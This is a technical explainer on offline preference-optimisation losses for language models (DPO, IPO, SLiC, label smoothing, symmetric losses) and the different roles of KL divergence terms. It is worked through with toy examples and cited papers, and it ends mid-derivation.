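# Ranking losses and reward-difference losses in offline preference optimisation, and KL terms tied to a reward model

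## Preference pairs, reward models and the KL-constrained objective

Offline preference optimisation methods fine-tune a language model on a fixed collection of comparisons between responses. In each comparison, a person or another model has picked the better of two answers to the same prompt. Training shifts the language model's probabilities towards answers like the preferred ones. These methods grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three basic steps. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally use reinforcement learning to raise the scores of answers the language model generates (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Offline methods keep the comparisons and sometimes the reward model, but the language model does not generate answers during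 training.

The methods differ mainly in their loss, the number that training minimises. Some losses use only which of two responses was preferred, while others also use how much higher a reward model scores the preferred one. Many losses include a KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, but papers use it for quite different purposes under nearly the same name. Distinguishing these purposes takes a little mathematics, most of it a single derivation.

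### The data and the models

A preference pair consists of a prompt x and two responses to it, the winner y_w and the loser y_l. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) follows the standard account, in which the starting model writes both responses and human labellers choose between them. But Lambert notes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of the same textbook, that a strong model now does the judging in most of the popular datasets. For two recent open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the developers took the winners from a model with 32 billion parameters and the losers from one with 0.6 billion. In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled several responses per prompt, scored them all with a reward model, and paired the top scorer with a randomly chosen one. The loss treats all these pairs alike, although the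 winner may be the response a person or model preferred, the one from the larger model, or the one with the highest reward score.

The setup uses three models. The policy, π_θ, is the language model being trained, with weights θ, and π_θ(y|x) is the probability it assigns to the whole response y given the prompt x. The reference model, π_ref, is the frozen model from which training starts, usually one already trained on written examples to follow instructions. (If the model that wrote the pairs is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first train a substitute on the winning responses alone.) The reward model, r, is a separate model that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Developers often build it by adding a single linear layer on top of a language model. Lambert argues that optimising against its score needs some restraint because the score is a proxy for what people want.

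Preference optimisation is "offline" when the dataset is not collected interactively with the model during training, as Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) define it in *Generalized Preference Optimization*. The reference model's probabilities for every response can therefore be computed and saved before training begins, which halves peak memory by Lambert's figure. The reward model's scores can be saved too, as Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, and scoring finished text is much faster than generating it. However, the loss covers only the responses in the dataset, so it does not constrain how the policy distributes its remaining probability among other responses.

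### From comparisons to scores

A reward model outputs numbers and the data contain only wins and losses, so something has to connect the two. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a general model of paired contests that also serves for ranking sports teams. It gives the probability that y_1 beats y_2 as

p(y_1 beats y_2 | x) = exp(r(x, y_1)) / [exp(r(x, y_1)) + exp(r(x, y_2))] = σ(r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2)),

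where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give even odds. A reward gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. To fit the reward model, one adjusts its weights until the observed wins are as probable as possible, that is, one minimises the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

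The formula depends only on the gap between the two scores. Adding 5 to every score for a prompt changes no probability, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of a reward. Developers commonly fix the level by convention, shifting the scores so that they average zero.

The model has two properties that cause problems later. First, it gives each response one number, which implies that all responses to a prompt form a single ranking. Tang and colleagues note that the reward-maximising set-up fits badly when preferences have no such order, as when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Second, if y_1 always beats y_2, the reward gap must be infinite to give probability 1, as Fisch and colleagues stress. Human preferences are seldom that consistent. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, cite agreement rates between annotators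 of 68% and 72% in two well-known RLHF projects. But when a dataset has only one label per pair, every preference in it appears certain.

### KL divergence in its two directions

For two distributions p and q over responses, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is

KL(p || q) = Σ_y p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)].

The KL divergence KL(p‖q) is the average of log(p(y)/q(y)) over responses y drawn from p. It measures how much more likely p makes those responses than q does, in nats if the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, and swapping p and q generally changes its value.

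A toy case makes the asymmetry plain, and it will do duty for much else. Suppose a prompt has just three possible responses.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 2 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 |

If a policy always answers A, which the reference model produces with probability 0.5, the reverse KL, KL(π_θ || π_ref), is log(1/0.5), about 0.69 nats. The reverse KL is large when the policy often produces answers that are rare under the reference model. The forward KL, KL(π_ref || π_θ), is infinite here because the reference model sometimes produces B and C and the policy never does. More generally, it is large when the policy stops producing answers that are common under the reference model.

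The direction of the KL divergence also matters when a policy cannot match its target exactly. *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard distinction between the two directions. Minimising KL(policy || target) is mode-seeking, so the policy concentrates on one of the target's peaks and may miss the others. Minimising KL(target || policy) is mean-seeking, because the policy must cover every peak and can end up putting probability on the regions between them, where the target has little.

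Papers name the two directions of KL divergence inconsistently. Ji and colleagues call the version with the target first "forward", while Sun and colleagues, using a different loss, call it "backward". The only safe way to specify the direction is to write out the arguments. Here "reverse" and "forward" refer to the penalty on leaving the reference model, and KL(π_θ || π_ref) is the reverse one.

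### The objective and its exact solution

RLHF asks for a policy with high reward that has not gone far from its starting point. Formally, for each prompt, it maximises

J(π_θ) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π_θ || π_ref),

where the expectation runs over responses drawn from the policy and β > 0 sets the exchange rate between reward and divergence. With a large β, the policy needs a lot of extra reward to justify a given departure.

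Rafailov and colleagues give the usual justification for the KL penalty, that it stops the policy from straying to responses on which the reward model is no longer accurate and that it preserves diversity. Korbak and colleagues make a stronger claim about diversity. They argue that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. They list reports of the resulting loss of fluency and variety in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation. They therefore regard the collapse as a flaw in the objective without the penalty. That seems right, at least for open-ended prompts, though they concede that for a task such as translation one could argue that only the single best output matters.

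The objective has an exact solution, and the route to it is short. Lambert goes through it line by line. The KL term is itself an average over the policy's responses, so both terms fit under one expectation:

J(π_θ) = −β E[log (π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β].

Since r/β = log exp(r/β), the reward can move into the denominator of the fraction, which becomes π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β). These numbers do not sum to 1 over all responses, so they are not yet a distribution. Dividing by their sum,

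Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β),

turns them into one:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

This is the reward-tilted policy, the reference model reweighted in favour of high-scoring responses. Substituting it back, and keeping account of the Z(x) that the division introduced, gives an identity that Ji and colleagues put at the centre of their method:

J(π_θ) = −β KL(π_θ || π*) + β log Z(x).

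The last term does not depend on the policy. The KL term is never negative and is zero only when π_θ = π* (Gibbs' inequality), so π* is the unique maximiser. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and the reward-tilted policy as the posterior.

With β = 1 in the three-response case, the weights are 0.5·e² ≈ 3.69 for A, 0.3·e ≈ 0.82 for B and 0.2 for C. Dividing by their sum, Z ≈ 4.71, gives probabilities of about 0.784, 0.173 and 0.042. This policy's divergence from the reference model, KL(π* || π_ref), is about 0.19 nats. Its expected reward is 1.74, so its objective is 1.74 − 0.19 = 1.55, which equals log Z. Always answering A would earn the full reward of 2 but incur a KL penalty of 0.69, for an objective of 1.31, barely above the 1.30 from staying at the reference model.

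Lowering β to 0.1 makes every reward term in the exponent ten times as large. A then has more than 99.99% of the probability, and the divergence rises to about 0.69 nats. Lowering β further would barely increase the divergence, because nearly all the probability is already on A.

In the β = 1 solution, response B's probability falls from 0.3 to 0.173, even though its reward is positive and higher than C's. Regardless of its reward's sign, a response gains probability only if that reward exceeds β log Z(x), which is 1.55 here.

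Nobody can compute π* this way for a real language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible text and takes a lot of computation even to estimate. Language models also generate one token at a time, and Ji and colleagues cite a proof that such models cannot represent every distribution of the reward-tilted form. The exact solution is therefore a target that a policy may only be able to approximate.

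### The implicit reward, and why Z(x) drops out

The formula for π* also works backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The logarithm on the right is the log-ratio, which measures how much more likely training has made a response. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that any policy π_θ, however it was obtained, is the exact solution of the KL-constrained objective for some reward. That reward is β times the policy's own log-ratio, and is called its implicit reward. It is fixed only up to a constant for each prompt, but the constant doesn't matter, because they also show that two rewards which differ by such a constant produce the same Bradley-Terry preferences and the same optimal policy.

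Now take two responses to the same prompt and subtract. The term β log Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels:

r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2) = β Δ,

where Δ is the log-ratio gap, the log-ratio of y_1 minus that of y_2, taken at the optimal policy. In the example with β = 1, the log-ratios of A, B and C are 0.45, −0.55 and −1.55. None of these equals the reward, since each is off by the same 1.55. But the gap between A and B is 1, that between A and C is 2, and these are exactly the reward gaps. With β = 0.1 the log-ratio gap between A and B would be 10, and multiplying by β brings it back to 1.

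Subtracting the rewards of two responses to the same prompt cancels the normalising constant, which is intractable. The difference requires only the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to the two responses, which is why every loss discussed here uses gaps. A ranking loss uses only which response won and increases the log-ratio gap, Δ. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, does this by replacing the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry likelihood with βΔ. A difference loss moves the scaled log-ratio gap towards a finite target, usually the reward gap, for instance by penalising the squared distance between them. Sun and colleagues describe the contrast as one between "which response is better" and "how much better".

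Cancelling Z(x) has a drawback when the preference pairs don't cover every response. Fisch and colleagues prove that matching all the reward gaps recovers the optimal policy if the pairs cover every possible response, but real datasets cover almost none of them. Suppose the data for the toy prompt contain only the pair (A, B). The reward-tilted policy has the right gap between them, but so does a policy with probabilities of about 0.082 for A, 0.018 for B and 0.900 for C, since it keeps A and B in the same proportion. This second policy has moved most of its probability to C, the worst of the three responses, and made the winner A far less likely than it was at the start. A loss built on the gap cannot distinguish the two policies using the pair (A, B) alone.

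### Three meanings of "a KL term tied to a reward model"

A phrase such as "KL regularisation with a reward model" can refer to any of three quantities, and they behave very differently.

*A KL between preference probabilities.* The reward gap for a pair implies a probability that the first response wins, σ(η × reward gap), where η scales the reward model's scores. The policy's log-ratio gap implies another, σ(βΔ). Sun and colleagues use the KL divergence from the first to the second as a loss, so training moves the policy's implied preferences towards the reward model's. This is a difference loss with KL divergence as the measure of distance. Each distribution has only two outcomes, "y_1 wins" and "y_2 wins", so the divergence measures a mismatch with the reward model on one pair and does not by itself limit how far the policy moves from the reference model.

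*A KL to the reward-tilted policy.* This is the KL(π_θ || π*) from the identity above, which compares two distributions over all possible responses. Minimising it is equivalent to maximising the whole KL-constrained objective, reward and penalty together. Korbak and colleagues warn that it differs from the penalty inside that objective. Because π* is intractable, practical methods approximate the divergence on a few sampled responses. Ji and colleagues draw K responses from the reference model, turn the rewards and the log-ratios into two distributions over those K, and compare them. With K = 2, this closely resembles the preference KL. They prove that as K goes to infinity, the gradient converges to that of the full divergence. The first two meanings are thus at opposite ends of a range of K, which may be partly why people confuse them.

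A loss can fit the policy to a reward model's reward gaps and separately penalise distance from π_ref with a KL term that has its own weight, γ. Fisch and colleagues, for example, add γ KL(π_ref || π_θ) to a squared fit. This is the forward KL, the opposite direction to the penalty in the RLHF objective, as they note in a footnote. The reward model appears only in the squared fit, not in the KL term.

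The toy prompt shows how much the three can differ. The table uses β = η = 1 and measures the preference KL only on the pair (A, B).

| Policy (A, B, C) | Preference KL on (A, B) | KL from policy to reward-tilted policy | Reverse KL to reference model | Forward KL to reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward-tilted policy (0.784, 0.173, 0.042) | 0 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
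| Mostly C (0.082, 0.018, 0.900) | 0 | 2.52 | 1.15 | 1.45 |
| Always A (1, 0, 0) | infinite | 0.24 | 0.69 | infinite |

The policy that has moved to C has a preference KL of zero but is the furthest of the four from the reward-tilted policy. A KL penalty to the reference model, in either direction, would distinguish these two policies, which is the practical reason for adding one when the pairs leave so much unconstrained. But the penalty is biased too, because it is zero for a policy that has learned nothing. The policy that always answers A is slightly nearer to the reward-tilted policy than the reference model is, at 0.24 nats against 0.25, but its preference KL is infinite, because the reward model gives B a 27% chance of beating A and the policy's implied preference gives it none.

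## Training on rankings alone

DPO is the standard ranking loss, and most of the problems that later work has found with such losses can be seen in its formula.

### The DPO loss and its gradient

With βΔ in place of the reward gap, the loss for fitting a reward model becomes a loss on the policy alone:

L(Δ) = −log σ(βΔ) = log(1 + exp(−βΔ)).

In effect the policy serves as its own reward model.

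The derivative of this loss with respect to the gap is −β σ(−βΔ). By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the weights is

−β σ(−βΔ) [∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x)].

Each gradient descent step raises the winner's log-probability and lowers the loser's. The factor σ(−βΔ), which is the probability under the implicit reward that the loser wins, scales the update. The reference model affects the gradient only through this factor. Since the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, Δ starts at 0 and the factor starts at one half for every pair.

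With β = 1, one pair gives these values:

| Gap Δ | Implied chance that the winner wins | Loss | Derivative with respect to Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.313 | −0.269 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | −0.007 |

When the gap Δ reaches 5, training has multiplied the odds of the winner against the loser by about 148. The gradient is then about 75 times smaller than at the start, but it still widens the gap. If the true reward gap for this pair were 1, training would keep increasing Δ well past that value. The loss also depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so it can fall while the winner becomes less likely, provided the loser's probability falls by a larger factor.

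### A family of losses

Tang and colleagues treat learning from rankings as binary classification, where the model predicts which of two responses won and is right if the gap Δ is positive. Counting errors gives a loss that is flat almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot use it. Statisticians have long replaced it with smoother functions, mostly convex ones, and each of these yields a preference loss f(βΔ). The logistic function gives DPO. The hinge function, used in support vector machines, gives SLiC, whose loss is max(0, 1 − βΔ). The original SLiC method also has a supervised term, which Tang and colleagues leave out. The squared function gives IPO, whose loss is lowest at one finite gap.

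Writing z for βΔ, the six losses they list compare as follows.

| Loss | f(z) | Slope at z = 0 | Curvature divided by size of slope at z = 0 | Effect once z exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + exp(−z)) | −0.5 | 0.5 | Weakening push upwards |
| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − z) | −1 | 0 | None |
| Squared (IPO) | (z − 1)² | −2 | 1 | Push back down |
| Exponential | exp(−z) | −1 | 1 | Weakening push upwards |
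| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − z)² | −2 | 1 | None |
| Savage | 1/(1 + exp(z))² | −0.25 | 0.5 | Weakening push upwards |

Tang and colleagues ask of f that it be convex and that it slope downwards at zero, so that the first steps of training widen the gap. (The Savage loss is actually not convex for z below about −0.69, though they include it.)

The losses differ most visibly in whether they stop widening the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. SLiC pushes at full strength until the gap reaches 1/β and then stops, whereas DPO never quite stops. Tang and colleagues compared six losses on a problem with three possible responses, a uniform reference model, and perfectly consistent data in which the first response beats the other two and the second beats the third. With β = 1, the logistic, exponential and Savage losses all produced a policy that always gives the first response,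 while the other three kept the policy closer to the reference model. Tang and colleagues note that real preferences are almost never this consistent, and that the logistic loss behaves reasonably well in practice.

They also extend the argument behind DPO to the whole family. For any such f, the policy that minimises the loss is the optimal KL-constrained policy for a reward that minimises the same f when fitted directly to the comparisons. None of these losses contains the KL penalty of the original objective, although this result may suggest that they do, which raises the question of what keeps the policy close to the reference policy.

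### The penalty inside the loss

Near the start of training Δ is small, and a smooth f is close to its second-order expansion:

f(βΔ) ≈ f(0) + f′(0) βΔ + ½ f″(0) β²Δ².

The constant has no effect. The middle term has a negative coefficient, so minimising it widens the gap. The last term is a squared penalty on the gap, smallest when the policy treats the two responses exactly as the reference model does. For DPO the expansion is

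0.693 − βΔ/2 + β²Δ²/8.

The push grows with β and the penalty with β², so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. In this approximation, every smooth member of the family is an IPO loss with β multiplied by the ratio in the fourth column of the table. DPO at a given β therefore starts out like IPO at half that β.

The approximation is accurate only when βΔ is small. At βΔ = 1 it gives 0.318 for DPO, against a true loss of 0.313, but at βΔ = 5 it gives 1.318, against 0.007. The quadratic rises after its minimum at βΔ = 2, whereas the logistic loss keeps falling and has no minimum. So DPO does contain a penalty for leaving the reference model, but the higher-order terms cancel it once the policy has moved far enough. The expansion is also a poor guide to the exponential loss, which has the same ratio at zero as IPO but ended at the same extreme policy as DPO in the three-response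 problem. The hinge loss has no curvature at zero, so the expansion can't show how it restrains the policy, which it does entirely through the corner at βΔ = 1.

Even where it is accurate, the penalty differs from KL(π_θ || π_ref), because the two average over different responses. The gradient of that KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of the log-ratio times ∇ log π_θ(y|x). The gradient of Δ² for two independent responses drawn from the policy, with the draws held fixed, has the same average up to a constant factor. This is because the cross terms in its expansion average to zero, since ∇ log π_θ has mean zero under the policy. The KL penalty is thus a squared penalty on gaps between responses that the policy currently produces, while the penalty in an offline loss covers gaps between responses collected before training.

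If the data for the earlier toy prompt contain only the pair (A, B), a policy with probabilities of 0.005, 0.003 and 0.992 has Δ = 0 and a dataset penalty of zero, but its KL divergence from the reference model is 1.55 nats.

Tang and colleagues built a different counterexample, in which the policy is a copy of the reference distribution shifted sideways by an adjustable amount. Both penalties are zero when the shift is zero, but the dataset penalty also has local minima at shifts far from zero, where gradient descent on it can get stuck while the KL divergence is still large. They chose the distributions more or less ad hoc and report that such cases are easy to find.

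Tang and colleagues' evidence from language models is milder. They trained summarisation models of 700 million parameters and tracked the dataset penalty and the KL divergence. The two rose and fell together with a large β, but with a small β the penalty grew quickly and soon became a poor indicator of the KL divergence. Where the two moved together, the KL divergence ran from roughly 0.3 to 30 and the penalty from roughly 0.03 to 3. They warn that small changes in the penalty can therefore go with much larger changes in the KL divergence. But both rose about a hundredfold, so the penalty looks like a usable guide near the reference model. It looks like a poor one further out, and it fails for losses with a small β, which most need a guide.

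### An optimum at infinity

Fisch and colleagues analyse what DPO converges to if training continues indefinitely. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy has a separate free parameter for each response, which lets each pair's gap change independently. A pair's loss approaches its lower bound of zero only as its gap goes to infinity, so every gap is infinite at the optimum for any β above zero.

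Since no probability can exceed 1, an infinite gap means that the loser's probability has gone to zero, while the winner's only has to stay positive. With the single pair (A, B), a policy that gives A 0.01%, B nothing and C 99.99% is as optimal as one that always answers A. Fisch and colleagues prove that a policy is optimal exactly when it gives every loser zero probability and every winner some probability. The rest may go to text that appears nowhere in the data.

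β changes how fast training gets there. For a single pair whose gap can move freely, gradient descent with very small steps obeys

βΔ + exp(βΔ) − 1 = β²t,

where t is the step size multiplied by the number of steps. With β = 1, a gap of 5 takes t ≈ 152, a gap of 10 takes about 22,000, and a gap of 20 takes nearly 500 million. With β = 0.1, the same gaps take about 115, 272 and 839. In practice a large β can therefore look very much like a limit on the gap, since nobody trains for long enough to see that it isn't one.

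Whether the optimum is infinite depends on how many labels each pair has. Suppose 100 people compare A with B and 73 choose A. The average loss is then −0.73 log σ(βΔ) − 0.27 log σ(−βΔ), which has its minimum at a finite value, βΔ = log(73/27), or about 1. This is the correct reward gap under the Bradley-Terry model. The optimum is infinite when a pair has only one label, which makes a 73% preference look like a certainty, or when the preference really is unanimous. Fisch and colleagues reply that real datasets usually have only one or a few labels per pair, and that policies have billions of parameters, far more than there are pairs.

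The proof uses disjoint pairs, but DPO can also go to the extreme when pairs share responses. It did so in Tang and colleagues' three-response problem because the wins were consistent with a single order. A cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, would keep the gaps finite, since widening one would narrow another.

Real models share parameters across responses, so a change that widens one gap may narrow another. If no setting of the weights ranks every pair correctly, the optimum can be finite, as it can with a cycle. As in ordinary logistic regression, the weights grow without bound when the model can separate the data perfectly, and a model with billions of parameters trained on tens of thousands of pairs probably can.

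Shared parameters also cause a difficulty. Fisch and colleagues study a simple policy that draws each word independently, with one parameter per word. Suppose the vocabulary has four words, the policy starts uniform, the winner is "the cat sat" and the loser is "the dog sat". The two shared words cancel out of the gap, so training raises the parameter for "cat", lowers the one for "dog" and leaves the other two unchanged. The winner's probability starts at 1/64, or 0.016. It rises to 0.022 when the gap reaches about 1.4, returns to its starting value at a gap of about 2.9, and falls to 0.002 by a gap of 6, when most of the probability is on "cat cat cat". Fisch and colleagues prove that, under this model, training generally moves probability from the winner towards text that repeats whichever word most distinguishes the winner from the loser.

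Early stopping helps with that pair if training stops at a gap of about 1.4. But if the winner and loser have no words in common and neither repeats a word, the winner's probability keeps rising as long as training continues. Both pairs must share one stopping time, and as Fisch and colleagues point out, it will come too late for pairs of similar responses or too early for pairs of different ones. A language model is far more flexible than a bag of words, so these numbers don't apply to it, but it plausibly faces the same conflict between similar and dissimilar pairs.

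### When the policy cannot express the reward

More labels would remove the infinite optimum. In *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) find a second problem that remains even with unlimited data and exact minimisation. The derivation of DPO assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over responses, but a real model has a fixed number of weights, and its implicit rewards cover only a small part of all possible rewards.

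With unlimited Bradley-Terry labels, minimising the DPO loss is the same as minimising

Σ n(pair) × KL(true preference || implied preference),

where n(pair) is the number of comparisons of that pair. This is the preference KL from earlier, with people's actual choice frequencies in place of a reward model's. If the policy can match every true preference, all the terms reach zero and the counts have no influence. If it can't, the counts decide which errors the policy makes.

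Their example has three responses, P, Q and R, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities in proportion to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1, so raising P's probability always lowers Q's. At the start, θ = 0, all three responses are equally likely and the expected reward is 1. If nearly all the comparisons are between P and R, P usually wins, and DPO raises θ until the implied reward gap between them matches the true gap of 1. With β = 1, this gives P a probability of 0.665, Q 0.090 and R 0.245. Q, the best response, is now the least likely, and the expected reward has fallen to 0.85.

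The labels are correct, and the starting policy covers every response equally. With equal numbers of all three comparisons, θ moves the other way and the expected reward rises to about 1.17. The direction reverses when comparisons of P with R are more than about 3.65 times as common as each of the other two kinds. Two-stage RLHF with an accurate reward model cannot fail like this. The reference model is always an available policy and has no KL penalty, so any policy that scores higher than it on the full objective must have at least as much expected reward.

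Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy, AuxDPO, which adds a free parameter to the implicit reward of each training response. A penalty confines these parameters to corrections that would leave the RLHF solution nearly unchanged when β is large. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and measured its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of questions from many academic subjects. The model scored 25.4% before this training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO.

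That is a big gain, but it is not clear that it comes from fixing misspecification, since IPO reached 31.7% in the same test without addressing the problem. This analysis is also in some tension with that of Fisch and colleagues. Gopalan and colleagues note that there are usually far fewer pairs than weights. A policy can then often fit every training pair, which makes infinite gaps the bigger concern. Limited capacity matters most when the data are plentiful, when labels are repeated, or when a large β keeps the policy close to the reference model. The dependence on pair counts is still a good reason to check which kinds of comparison dominate a dataset.

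### When the reference model favours the loser

DPO rewards improvement over the reference model, so a policy that starts from a bad reference can improve and still give the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem.

Let g be the log-probability of the winner minus that of the loser under one model, so that Δ = g_θ − g_ref. The reward-tilted policy has

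g* = g_ref + (reward gap)/β.

Suppose the reference model makes the loser about 20 times as likely as the winner, so that g_ref = −3, and the reward gap is 1. With β = 1, the optimum is g* = −2, and the loser is still 7.4 times as likely. With β = 0.1, g* = 7 and the winner is far more likely. The optimal policy makes the winner more likely than the loser only if g_ref is greater than −(reward gap)/β.

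Yang and colleagues describe the effect as a margin. As β grows, the DPO loss divided by β approaches the hinge loss max(0, g_ref − g_θ), which is zero once the policy favours the winner by at least g_ref. This target is negative when the reference model favours the loser. In the example it is −3, so a policy at −2.9 has zero loss in the limit. At ordinary values of β the loss is smooth, and its gradient still favours the winner past the target. But by the point where the policy favours neither response, the gradient has shrunk to σ(β g_ref) of its full strength. In the example that fraction is 0.047 with β = 1 and 0.43 with β = 0.1, so the effect is serious only when β is large enough, given the reference model's error.

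From this they conclude that DPO and RLHF have equivalent objectives only if the optimal policy prefers the winner in every pair. That seems too strong, because the identity between the reward gap and βΔ holds whatever the sign of g*, and with enough Bradley-Terry labels DPO's minimum for the pair above is also at −2. Yang and colleagues themselves say that RLHF ends up preferring the loser here, though they call this the optimal trade-off between reward and KL. The two methods differ when each pair has only one label, for the reason Fisch and colleagues give, and the DPO loss then eventually pushes g_θ past zero. The result does establish that neither objective requires the winner to be more probable than the loser.

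It is less obvious that a model should be trained to make the winner more probable than the loser. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so longer responses are nearly always less probable. If log-probability falls by an average of half a nat per token, a winner 50 tokens longer than the loser starts with a log-probability 25 nats lower, even if the reference model distinguishes good responses from bad ones well.

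The proposed remedy, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), adds a term to the RLHF objective that raises g_θ directly. The resulting loss subtracts a margin proportional to 1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x) from βΔ before applying the logistic function. As written, the formula needs a tiny coefficient, because a 200-token response with an average probability of one half per token has a probability of 2^(−200), and the margin uses the reciprocal. A second version sets a minimum value m for g_θ. Its loss is ordinary DPO when g_ref is far above m, but when g_ref is far below m it becomes approximately −log σ(β(g_θ − m)), which doesn't depend on the reference model. The method therefore enforces the right order by removing the anchor to the reference model only on pairs where that model's ranking differs from the label.

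In tests on Llama 3 8B Instruct, CPO won 32.6% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, while DPO won 28.9%. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended requests, the length-controlled win rate was 26.6% for CPO and 25.1% for DPO. Extra margin can help for many reasons, so these figures are weak evidence about the sign of the target.

### Wrong labels

When the reference model disagrees with a label, the label may also be wrong, and DPO handles that case badly. If the policy rightly favours the response marked as the loser, with Δ = −5, the derivative at β = 1 is −0.993, so DPO pushes the policy towards the worse response with almost the maximum possible strength.

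Label smoothing is the simplest correction. It replaces the certain label with a probability 1 − ε that the marked winner is really the better response:

L = −(1 − ε) log σ(βΔ) − ε log σ(−βΔ).

The smoothed loss has its minimum at βΔ = log((1 − ε)/ε), which is about 2.2 for ε = 0.1, and beyond that point the gradient changes sign. Smoothing therefore also replaces the infinite optimum with a finite target for each pair. The target is the same for every pair because the loss still contains no information about how much better the winner is.

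Robust DPO (rDPO) takes a different approach. As Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, describe it, the method assumes a known error rate and constructs a loss whose average over noisy labels equals the ordinary loss on clean ones. Writing ℓ(z) for the logistic loss, the standard construction of this kind is

[(1 − ε) ℓ(βΔ) − ε ℓ(−βΔ)] / (1 − 2ε).

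The second term has the opposite sign from the one in label smoothing, and so the opposite effect. On a pair with a single label, the gradient that widens the gap levels off at ε/(1 − 2ε), or 0.125 for ε = 0.1 and β = 1, instead of falling to zero. The correction is right on average over many labels, but on single-label pairs that the policy can fit independently, it drives the gap to infinity faster than DPO does.

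Nishimori and colleagues instead use symmetric losses, for which ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is a constant K. One example is the sigmoid loss σ(−z), where K = 1. If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the average loss on the noisy data is

(1 − ε) R + ε (K − R) = (1 − 2ε) R + εK,

where R is the average loss on clean data. As long as ε is below one half, whichever policy does best on the noisy labels also does best on the clean ones, and nobody needs to know ε. The derivatives with respect to Δ, at β = 1 and with ε = 0.1 where it applies, show how differently the four losses act.

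| Δ | DPO | Label smoothing | Unbiased correction | Sigmoid loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −0.993 | −0.893 | −1.118 | −0.007 |
| 0 | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.625 | −0.25 |
| 1 | −0.269 | −0.169 | −0.394 | −0.197 |
| 5 | −0.007 | +0.093 | −0.132 | −0.007 |

The sigmoid loss gives almost no gradient on a pair when the policy strongly prefers the response labelled worse. This limits the effect of wrong labels, but it also means that training does little to correct the policy if it starts to drift away from a correct label.

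The sigmoid loss also discards more information about the strength of a preference than DPO does. When 73 of 100 people choose A, the average loss is 0.73 − 0.46 σ(βΔ), which keeps falling as the gap Δ grows, so repeated labels don't give it the finite, correct optimum they give DPO. Nishimori and colleagues accept this, and prove that an implicit reward that puts all responses in the right order is enough to raise the expected true reward above the reference model's. Their proof that the loss recovers this order assumes that the data cover every possible pair.

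The noise model also allows errors to favour one side, as when an annotator tends to pick whichever answer came from the better-known model. Swapping the two responses in a pair swaps its label, so one-sided errors affect the average loss in the same way as errors that favour neither side and occur at the same overall rate. If the first response is truly better in 80% of pairs, and annotators mislabel half of the remaining 20% and nothing else, the overall rate is 10%. However, the error rates must be the same for all pairs with the same true label, so the guarantee no longer applies if annotators make most of their mistakes on close calls.

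## Fitting reward differences with a squared loss

Label smoothing keeps the log-ratio gap finite by assuming that every label has a small chance of being wrong. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), the squared-loss member of Tang and colleagues' family, keeps it finite by changing the objective. Its loss is a regression that pulls the gap for every labelled pair towards the same constant. Replacing that constant with the difference between the reward model's scores for the two responses gives a reward-difference loss. The policy can then learn how much better each preferred response is, but it also learns any error in the scale of the reward model's scores.

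### IPO's constant target

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, start from an objective that contains preference probabilities instead of rewards. With y drawn from the policy and a rival y′ drawn from μ, the policy that wrote the dataset's responses, it maximises

E[Ψ(p(y beats y′))] − β KL(π_θ || π_ref),

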